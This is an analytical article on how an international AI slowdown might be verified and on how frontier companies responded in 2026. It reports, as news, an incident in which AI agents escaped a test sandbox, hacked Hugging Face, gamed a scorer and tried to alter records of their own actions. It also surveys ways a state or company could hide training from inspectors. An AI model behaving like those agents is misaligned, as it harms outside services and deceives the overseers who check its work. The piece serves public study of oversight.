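Anthropic thought AI was harder to check because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose inputs, and because a developer that cheated could take the lead.

The comparison with silos makes arms control sound easier than it was, since most of the missiles that the INF Treaty banned travelled on trucks. A large training run also leaves visible signs, because it needs a great many chips and as much electricity as a small city. But a developer could still hide one by using a data centre that nobody else knows about, or by using a known data centre and claiming that the chips are serving customers. Satellites can help find a secret data centre, but they are almost useless for detecting a secret training run inside a known one. The INF Treaty had no close equivalent to the second method, because a missile's range and purpose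 are hard to change from one hour to the next.

The second problem exists because AI's inputs are general-purpose. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) explain why specialists find this discouraging in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. The paper is about AI's effect on nuclear and biological weapons, but much of its analysis also applies to a slowdown. Arms control treaties have usually limited capabilities that states could define and monitor, whereas AI's main effects may come through the systems it changes, which nobody can count. The paper draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that restraint is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is deeply embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Shaw and colleagues think AI has both features "in spades".

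So an inspector has to find out what the chips are doing, rather than just look for forbidden objects. But a developer's chips handle its customers' data and its most valuable trade secrets. The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk solved a small version of this problem by letting inspectors check one thing about the missile while revealing little else. Much of the technical work on AI verification is an attempt to build something similar for data centres.

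AI developers would also have a different kind of incentive to cheat than nuclear powers had. A few dozen hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with tens of thousands of warheads, but one hidden AI model might matter a great deal if it could then build better ones. The more a developer could gain by cheating, the more reliable inspections must be to deter it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from a similar premise, that AI could greatly amplify a state's power and that the United States and China are investing in it for that reason. Still, it is uncertain whether AI models will speed up their own improvement in this way. A developer that cheated would also have to use its hidden model to benefit from it, and a company that suddenly offered customers a far better product would raise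 suspicion. A developer that used the model only for more research could keep it secret the longest.

A fourth difference, which Anthropic did not mention, is that the INF Treaty set the limit at zero, so a single banned missile anywhere was proof of a violation. A pacing agreement would allow some training and forbid the rest, so inspectors would have to measure how much training was happening and what kind. A total halt would be much easier to check, because an idle data centre uses little power and gives off little heat. IFP argued that without better verification technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

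### How large would a secret training run be?

Suppose a developer wanted to carry out a training run of 10^26 operations in secret. An H100 chip running at about 40% of its peak speed sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run would take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. On 100,000 chips it would last 29 days. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. The whole cluster would need around 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes.

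Newer chips can complete the same run in fewer chip-days. Each chip in Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 system performs up to about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the same number format. At 40% of that speed, the run takes 1.16 million chip-days, which is 12 days on 100,000 chips or 29 days on 40,000. Each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for other equipment, so 40,000 chips would draw about 80 megawatts. Many developers now do part of their training in a less precise number format that is roughly twice as fast, which would further reduce the time or number of chips needed.

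A violator who spread the same run over a year would need only about 3,200 Blackwell chips and 6 megawatts, the size of an ordinary business data centre. Monitoring under an agreement lasting several years would therefore need to cover sites that could be left out of a three-month one.

The limit itself would also age. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continued, the hardware needed to match today's 10^26 run in 29 days would shrink like this:

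| Years from now | Operations needed | Blackwell chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 40,000 | 80 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6,700 | 13 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 2.2 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 190 | 0.4 MW |

After three years the chips would fit into three racks, so an inspectorate that could find every large data centre in the world would still miss them.

The table probably exaggerates how fast this would happen during a real slowdown. The sixfold rate comes from years when companies were spending heavily on experiments to improve their algorithms, and a slowdown would presumably cut those experiments. A violator would also need compute for trial runs before the final one, and matching a model everyone already has wouldn't give it the lead. Even at the sixfold rate, a violator training a model that would take 10^27 operations today would still need 1.7 × 10^26 a year from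 now, which is a large run.

On the other hand, the starting point may be too high, since Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26. The calculation also leaves out automated research, in which a developer runs models it already has and may not train anything large for months.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a technical survey from June 2025, reaches much the same view of small sites, though without the arithmetic. It says that inspectors would ideally leave out data centres too small for large-scale training, which would make verification cheaper and less intrusive. But the size needed for such training keeps falling, and developers are learning to combine several small sites into one training run, so even data centres with hundreds or a few thousand chips may need monitoring.

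### Counting the chips

The simplest way to start is to track chips from the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and only three companies supply most of the fast memory that goes with them. An inspectorate could record every chip as it left the production line, follow it through each sale, and visit the data centre to check that it was still there. This would show who has enough chips for a large training run and roughly where those chips are, but not what anyone does with them.

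This method is the closest to ready because much of the information is already in the companies' sales records. IFP wants the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, to keep track of sales of American chips. The main gaps are chips sold before anyone kept a register, chips smuggled through shell companies, and chips that a country makes for itself.

Small errors in a chip register would also matter. Suppose there were 10 million Blackwell-class chips in the world and inspectors could account for 99% of them. The remaining 100,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days. They would probably be scattered among many owners, and most would be broken, mislabelled or in storage, but inspectors couldn't be sure of that. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with small quantities of uranium and plutonium that large plants can't account for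 in their records. A chip register therefore works best as a guide to where inspectors should look.

### Looking for data centres

A violator with unregistered chips would still need a building to house them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six layers of verification, lists several ways to find a hidden data centre. Satellites and aircraft can photograph construction, and infrared images can detect waste heat. Suppliers' public statements and private records can also help, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips. News reports and social media posts sometimes reveal a site. Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites and check declared ones for hidden rooms.

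These methods would probably find an 80-megawatt data centre in open country, because it needs large cooling equipment and its own grid connection, both of which commercial satellites can already photograph. A 6-megawatt site would be much less likely to be found, because many warehouses, factories and hospitals use that much power. A government could also hide a large cluster inside an aluminium smelter, which already uses hundreds of megawatts, or build it underground and release the heat into a river. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that spreading training over many smaller clusters makes detection harder.

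The pictures are of little use without visits to suspicious sites, since an image can rarely prove what is inside a building. The Soviet Union and the United States couldn't agree on such visits in 1963. The INF Treaty did not really solve this problem, because its short-notice visits covered only places that the two countries had themselves listed, and neither could demand to look inside any building it liked.

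### Watching the chips at work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. When thousands of chips train a large model, they repeatedly calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together and the traffic between them is heavy. Chips that answer customers' questions work in much smaller groups, and their load varies with customer demand over the day. The IFP report describes meters that would fit onto existing equipment, record measurements such as power draw, and infer the type of work without any sensitive data leaving the building. Inspectors could use cameras, which most data centres already have, to check that nobody tampers with the meters or removes chips.

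Other designs put the monitor inside the chip, where secure circuits would confirm particular facts about how the chip is used. Nvidia already sells a feature called Confidential Computing that protects data while a chip processes it, and IFP has in mind a more robust version. Another option is to restrict the hardware so that chips can exchange data quickly only with a few neighbours. They could still run models for customers but would be poor at training a large model together.

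But the difference between training and use is getting smaller. In reinforcement learning, a model spends most of its time producing attempts at a problem, so its power use looks much like that of a model serving customers. Research by AI agents is even harder to distinguish from serving customers, since the agents are existing models in ordinary use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that some of these methods are highly specific to pretraining as companies do it today, and that a state in control of its own data centres might deliberately blur the distinction. A meter that can detect pretraining could support a limit on perplexity or on large runs. It would help much less with a limit on automated research, which is what worried Anthropic most.

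Nobody has yet shown that any of this works against a determined opponent. IFP considers none of the technologies mature, and most of the promising ones do not yet have a working prototype. Monitors built into new chips would not cover the millions of chips already in use.

### Repeating part of the work

A more direct check is for inspectors to repeat some of the developer's computation. The developer declares every job its chips carry out and regularly saves a copy of the model during training. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so it can't later substitute a different one without being caught. The inspectors pick some stretches of the record at random. For each stretch, they start from one saved copy, repeat the declared calculation on a trusted machine, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy.

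Inspectors don't have to repeat very much. If a share *f* of the stretches is false and they check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 1% of the record were false, 300 checks would catch the developer 95% of the time. In a record of 10,000 stretches, those checks would repeat only 3% of the work. A developer that falsified a single stretch would almost certainly not be caught, but it could hardly fit a frontier training run into one ten-thousandth of its computing.

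This method has practical difficulties. Two chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so inspectors must allow some tolerance, which a clever cheat might exploit. The trusted machine also has to process the developer's data and code without leaking either. More fundamentally, the method tests only whether the record is true. It can't find chips that the developer never declared, or determine whether an honestly described experiment counts as safety or capability research.

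An AI inspector might help with that last question. A trusted AI system would read everything, including the code and the researchers' notes, report only whether the developer broke the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. It could apply far more judgement than a power meter. But both sides would have to trust a model trained by one of them or by somebody else, and the developer under inspection would have a strong incentive to write notes that mislead it. Shaw and colleagues suggest more modest uses of AI in inspection, such as spotting changes in satellite images, combining procurement records with other weak signals, and building digital replicas of sensitive sites so that inspectors can prepare better questions before they arrive.

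Imperfect methods can catch most violations when combined. Three that each caught 40% would together catch 78% if they failed independently. But a developer with a secret stock of chips in a secret building would evade the sales register, the meters and the repeated calculations all at once. The register and the search for hidden buildings therefore deserve more effort than one might think from the technical papers' long lists of methods.

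### From papers to equipment

By optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, according to IFP. No organisation is responsible for having the equipment ready if governments or companies suddenly need it. IFP proposes a public-private AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which the US government's testing centre, CAISI, would lead together with industry. The consortium would decide which facts about AI computing might need verifying and by when, then give out grants and keep the work on schedule. It would also give the companies a place to discuss verification with one another, and would advise US diplomats on what an agreement could realistically include.

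Its first practical task would be to get hardware. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost over $3 million, and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. University groups usually can't afford that. IFP wants AI and cloud companies to donate equipment for shared testbeds, where researchers could build monitors and try to break them.

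The most useful proposal is probably a contest in which each team runs real AI work on a small cluster, using less than a megawatt, under a mock agreement with the other teams. Teams would win prizes for violating the agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had violated it. People currently make up the chance that an inspector would catch a violation when they need a number for an example, and the contest would give some evidence of the real chance. But a government with a secret data centre would be much harder to catch than a team of engineers with a small cluster, so any detection rate from the contest would be an upper limit.

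The consortium would then coordinate building a pilot data centre in which every part of the work is verifiable, to find out whether the components work together and what they cost at a realistic scale. IFP expects this to take several attempts, and it wants intelligence agencies to look for ways round the safeguards. It also recommends research programmes at the National Science Foundation and at DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA has done similar work before, when its Project Vela developed ways to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 test ban.

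The comparison with Vela is incomplete, because the United States could build those sensors by itself and watch from a distance, whereas meters and secure chips have to sit inside the other side's data centres. A foreign government would want to take them apart first to make sure they couldn't spy on it or switch off its chips. It might reasonably prefer equipment it had helped to design. A consortium that served only American companies could solve the engineering problems and still produce equipment that no other country would install.

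### Spies and whistleblowers

Until this equipment exists, companies or governments that want an agreement will have to rely mostly on intelligence. IFP recommends that US agencies use intercepted communications, human sources, satellite images and chip trade records to learn where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and what they use it for. It compares this to how the agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors. These methods are available now and, unlike meters and repeated calculations, can find things a developer didn't declare.

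Intelligence is a poor way to settle disputes, however. An agency may lose a source by revealing how it knows something, but if it keeps that secret, others have to take its word. The dispute over the 9M729 missile went on like this for five years. Intelligence agencies also make mistakes, as the Americans and British did about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and a false accusation could end an agreement as easily as a real violation. Companies are worse off than governments here, because they have no lawful way to spy on one another.

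Employees can do some of this checking. Building a frontier model takes a large team, and many of its members would know if their company was breaking a public agreement. If 200 people knew and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. Laws to protect whistleblowers, which IFP also recommends, are cheap compared with new chips and could be in force within a year or two.

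The protection would weaken as AI took over more of the work and fewer people knew the secret. With 20 people, the chance of a report in the same example falls to 18%. A 1% chance per person is probably far too high in a country where an employee would go to prison for reporting. Whistleblowers would therefore be most useful for checking American and European companies during the next few years.

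### Evaluators inside the company

Embedding evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, is the only method that a frontier developer has already begun to use for this purpose. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. This was the first step in a three-step plan. The second was common limits among companies in democratic countries, and the third was an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei called admitting them the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable.

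Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, reported that a team from METR had started work. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said it chose this arrangement because the public can't see all the evidence about its safety, but evaluators can see it and publish their conclusions. Some of the evidence would help criminals, and some is commercially sensitive, including information about compute and training. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

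Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautions that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

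Unlike a meter, evaluators like these can ask a researcher what an experiment is for, read the discussion around it, and notice when a team that has supposedly moved to safety work is still improving the next model. A company would struggle to hide training in its own data centres for long from six technically skilled people who regularly mix with its staff.

The early record is mixed. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models ran from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before the October announcement. Its terms were also looser for the company than those announced, and METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Even so, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether its July models might have crossed an early warning threshold, which an evaluator under Anthropic's control would have been unlikely to do.

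The summary by Bot Mutiny includes a less encouraging detail. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. That division was one of the most relevant facts for checking a slowdown, since many of the proposals for pacing ask developers to move compute from capabilities to safety. In September, Anthropic had itself named compute allocation among the measures that embedded evaluators would monitor. There may have been an innocent reason for dropping the check, such as a shortage of time or the difficulty of sorting experiments into two groups. But Anthropic was able to cancel part of its own inspection, which the hosts of the American inspectors at Votkinsk could not do.

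SE Gyges (2026) had predicted trouble of this kind. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* answered its title question with an unqualified no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties. Gyges also argued that METR was too small for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. To Gyges, the proposal looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

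That last accusation seems unfair given what METR has since published. METR took no payment for the assessment except free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. The points about size and authority are stronger. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies, whereas a bank can't ask a government supervisor to leave because it dislikes the report. A law giving evaluators a right of entry, as Amodei proposed in November, would remove much of this problem in the United States.

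It would do much less to reassure a competitor. OpenAI might accept METR's word about Anthropic, since METR works with both. But a Chinese developer would have to trust an American non-profit whose reports Anthropic had edited, and Anthropic would be just as doubtful of an evaluator that Beijing had approved. The INF Treaty avoided this problem by having each side inspect the other. Rival companies could hardly place their own engineers in each other's offices, so they would need evaluators from several countries, or a body they had all helped to choose.

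Evaluators in San Francisco can also learn almost nothing about a country that doesn't admit them. They can establish that Anthropic has stopped, which is useful to everyone else, but Anthropic's condition for stopping was being able to verify that the others had. For a country that keeps inspectors out, the evidence would come from chip sales, satellites and spies. These might well reveal a new cluster of 40,000 chips, but they would be much less likely to show whether a known data centre had been used that month to answer customers' questions or to train the next model.

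## How did rival companies respond?

In June 2026, no rival joined Anthropic's call for an option to pause. Over the following months, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of its own AI agents, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. By the evening of 12 September, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's xAI) had all agreed that AI development should slow down, but they were much less clear about what they would do.

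### June and July

Reuters asked five rivals about the call, but none replied in time for the story that Dawn ran on 6 June. Two days later OpenAI published a plan by Altman and Pachocki that addressed some of the same issues. OpenAI said it had long believed that an international organisation should eventually coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of the organisation's goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work could keep pace.

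This gave a rough answer to the question of who would adjudicate a pause, which Anthropic had left open. It also helps explain Gizmodo's later report that both companies had backed an international committee in June, which was roughly true of OpenAI. But in the same plan, OpenAI listed an automated AI researcher as one of its three main goals, and this was the development Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow.

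The campaign group ControlAI criticized both companies in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, published the day after OpenAI's plan. It pointed out that neither had called for a slowdown, and took Anthropic's vague language as a sign that companies will not lead one. ControlAI was right about the wording, but its prediction looks too strong now that Anthropic has unilaterally postponed a training run, even if only by six weeks.

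Later in June, company leaders joined heads of government at a meeting of the G7, the group of large democratic economies. The companies proposed a common framework for setting AI standards, in which they and governments would share some of the oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society also helped write the standards.

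In July two rivals offered more specific plans. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led watchdog that would screen the most advanced models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the watchdog could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew. Hassabis modelled it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea within a week.

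Altman preferred an approach modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. As Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) describes it, a US-led forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and anyone who refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. That threat would work well on countries that depend on American AI, but much less well on China, which has strong developers of its own.

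Both plans went further than Anthropic's June post in naming an institution. Neither Hassabis nor Altman was proposing that companies slow down that summer.

### The employees' statement

In late July, employees of the frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for pacing the whole frontier did not exist. The employees asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

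The employees' request was close to what Favaro and Clark had written in June, except that it addressed a particular government. The employees wanted a way to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to use it yet.

An early version of the page has 1,171 signatories. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gave a higher figure on 29 July, and the total later passed 1,300. Many of the best-known signatories run research at their companies:

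| Company | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer; Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, co-founders |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer; Boaz Barak |
| Google | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, vice-president for AI safety and alignment |
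| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, vice-president for AI research; Summer Yue, director of alignment and risk |
| Thinking Machines | John Schulman, chief scientist |

Zhao, Pachocki and Chen are in charge of making models more capable, so the statement has influential supporters outside the companies' safety teams. But the signatories didn't commit their employers to anything. According to the site, their comments are personal and don't necessarily represent any company's views. Amodei was the only chief executive among the twenty people listed most prominently.

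Some of the comments went further than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that developers had to coordinate to slow the race. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the US government got involved.

### The Hugging Face incident

About a week before the statement, OpenAI had admitted that its models were behind an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype on a set of difficult hacking problems. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and lacked the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products. They were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they found a way to message one another, got onto the internet and broke into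 Hugging Face and several other services.

OpenAI took a week to find evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) gives the sequence in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI, a worried customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found the evidence on 20 July and said publicly a day later that its agents were responsible.

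OpenAI then asked the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the 700 with the one or two agents people had previously suspected.

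The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers, as news reports had said. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and they spent most of their effort making those answers look honestly obtained to the scorer. They also tried to alter the records of their own actions.

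This is more worrying than ordinary cheating on a test. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days on a project nobody had assigned them, and they tried to deceive the system meant to check their work. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to spend on a task that might be impossible. Developers will want to give agents very hard problems and plenty of time, because that is how AI would do original research.

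The agents obtained data from Hugging Face, but Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Altman said it was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally". Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents, which made it harder to blame this one solely on carelessness at OpenAI.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The activity that led to the attack had begun in May. Outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own report for those earlier months and for OpenAI's slow reaction, and the report doesn't include the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents.

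Hassabis published his plan two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the incident did not start the industry's interest in slowing down, but it gave people a real case to cite. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, put it first among the reasons opinion had shifted by September. He also mentioned an Anthropic report on people who had tried to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons, and the growing number of scientists giving warnings. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, then echoed the warning.

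### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. In June Anthropic had wanted the ability to slow down, but Amodei now wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons why he had changed his mind over the previous few months.

The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the building of the next generation. METR's November assessment broadly supports this for Anthropic, though it puts the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

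The second reason was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei argued that agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He offered this as a personal worry and did not show how he had arrived at the timeline. The more general point doesn't depend on the timeline, since the Hugging Face attack did little damage partly because the agents were limited in what they could do, and those limits are receding quickly. Amodei thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

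Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models show the problems researchers need to solve, and he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

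The essay's three steps, which could happen in any order, are the embedded evaluators, an agreement among companies in democracies on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and coordination with authoritarian governments.

Amodei divided the third step into agreements of increasing difficulty, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have all countries test models for dangerous abilities before release. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

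Amodei acknowledged that the second step has a limit. If companies in democracies delay their progress by more than their lead over Chinese developers, the Chinese developers will overtake them. For example, if American companies are eight months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers carry on as before, the two will be level after 16 months. The Americans will have made eight months' worth of progress in that time, a delay of eight months. Slowing down more gently would make the lead last longer but wouldn't increase the total delay possible without falling behind. If the Americans slowed down by only a quarter, the two would be level after 32 months, and the delay would still be eight months.

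If the lead is less than a year, the second step can't provide the year or two that Amodei wanted unless Chinese developers slow down too. They might slow down somewhat without any agreement, because part of their progress comes from learning from American models. Otherwise, most of the benefit depends on the third step, which companies control least.

### Who endorsed it, and who committed to anything?

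The replies came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk quoted the essay an hour after it appeared and wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who is also Alphabet's chief scientist, said the essay "points towards the right path forward", but that the details needed more work.

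Musk's response surprised Berkowitz, who said Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for the industry to slow down. But Musk had backed the 2023 call for a six-month pause, so his response was partly a return to an old position. Before the essay came out, OpenAI had already promised to work with other labs on safety standards "with or without government support", and to push for international agreement on when AI development should "slow or stop".

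Altman was the only one of the three to promise something specific. He called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Altman had told employees the company was considering slowing development, and that OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen the safeguards. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a stock market listing could be expensive, although a company may have many reasons to do it.

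Musk and Hassabis endorsed the direction without saying what SpaceXAI or Google would do differently. Berkowitz's conclusion that the industry's leaders had "vowed to limit themselves" is therefore too generous. Even the promise about evaluators limits nothing by itself, since a company can let outsiders watch and still work as fast as before. Nobody said that weekend how much slower their company would go, or for how long.

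David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who feared that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, made the same point that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to limit the pace of frontier AI development without waiting for the government. His dare is a fair test of whether the companies meant what they said. By early December, Anthropic had partly met it with its six-week delay and its 14-day wait, while OpenAI had only proposed limits. A White House accord had also encouraged the whole industry to take steps like Anthropic's use of evaluators.

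A less cynical explanation for the lack of firm commitments is that the companies saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, as Martin thought. AI stocks also fell in the days after the essay. If investors punish companies for merely talking about a slowdown, a company that slowed down alone could expect worse. Still, this doesn't explain why Google and SpaceXAI didn't at least promise to admit evaluators, a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

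### Meta, Chinese developers and open weights

Meta was not among the four companies whose leaders spoke up on 12 September. Its chief AI scientist and other senior staff had signed the July statement, and it had seen its own models escape containment, so people inside the company clearly took the problem seriously. But this does not establish a company position. It is fair to conclude only that Meta said less publicly than OpenAI or Google.

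No leading Chinese developer joined the September endorsements either. Berkowitz wrote that no one in China was having "the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment". In July, the same week that the plan for an American watchdog gathered support, the Chinese company Moonshot released a powerful new model, Kimi K3, and President Xi Jinping signalled that China would keep supporting open-source AI.

A slowdown among the leading companies would give open-weight developers time to catch up, but the rules that come with it could hurt them. Axios noted in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Open-weight models are also a problem for any agreement on pacing, because no one can recall them after release. If a developer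 outside the agreement publishes a model close to the frontier, everyone else can use it as a starting point for their own research.

Support for slowing down came mostly from companies already ahead. They had the most power to slow frontier development, but the developers just behind them, who would gain most from continuing, had made no commitments.

### Did Anthropic change its position?

As its rivals moved closer to Anthropic's position, Anthropic's wording kept changing. Favaro and Clark wrote the June text for the company. Amodei wrote the later texts, two essays and a 6 December post on X, under his own name. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported the post, and The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quoted part of it.

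| Date | Wording | Who would have to take part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | The world should have the option "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" | Developers at or near the frontier, in several countries |
| 12 September | "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress" | Companies in democracies, then other countries if possible |
| 30 November | Stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" | Not specified |
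| 6 December | "a truly global, verifiable pause" | All major countries, including China |

The June and September positions are consistent. In June, Anthropic wanted the world to be able to pause if it ever had to, and in September, Amodei asked for a milder but immediate slowdown. He had hinted at this in June, when he told an interviewer that society could adapt better "if we slow things down a little bit", according to ThePrint.

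The November wording is harder to reconcile with the rest. Calling a pause "infeasible" is no great problem, because an attempt can be worth making at long odds, and in December Amodei still put the chance of China joining at "very low" and added "but we should try". But it makes little sense to try for something undesirable. In November Amodei gave three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believed it could be built safely. A global pause that includes China removes the first reason if verification works. The other two remain, since people would still have to wait for the benefits, and if AI can be built safely without a pause, one was no more necessary in December than in November.

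In November, Amodei was most likely thinking of a pause by the United States or its allies alone, and he most likely meant the post six days later as a clarification. The Express Tribune's account of the post supports this reading, since his main point was that American companies should not pause unilaterally. If so, the two positions are consistent and close to Anthropic's original one in June. But the November essay doesn't specify a unilateral pause, so an official who read only that essay would reasonably conclude that Anthropic saw no point in negotiating a pause, which is the opposite of what the December post suggests.

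Amodei also has not made clear what he thinks a pause would add to pacing. In September he hoped slowing down would gain an extra year or two for safety research, and in December he said a global pause could gain at least that much. If both would gain about the same amount of time, pacing is the better choice, because it is easier to agree on and delays fewer of the benefits. The "at least" may mean he expects more from a pause, but he did not say how much more.

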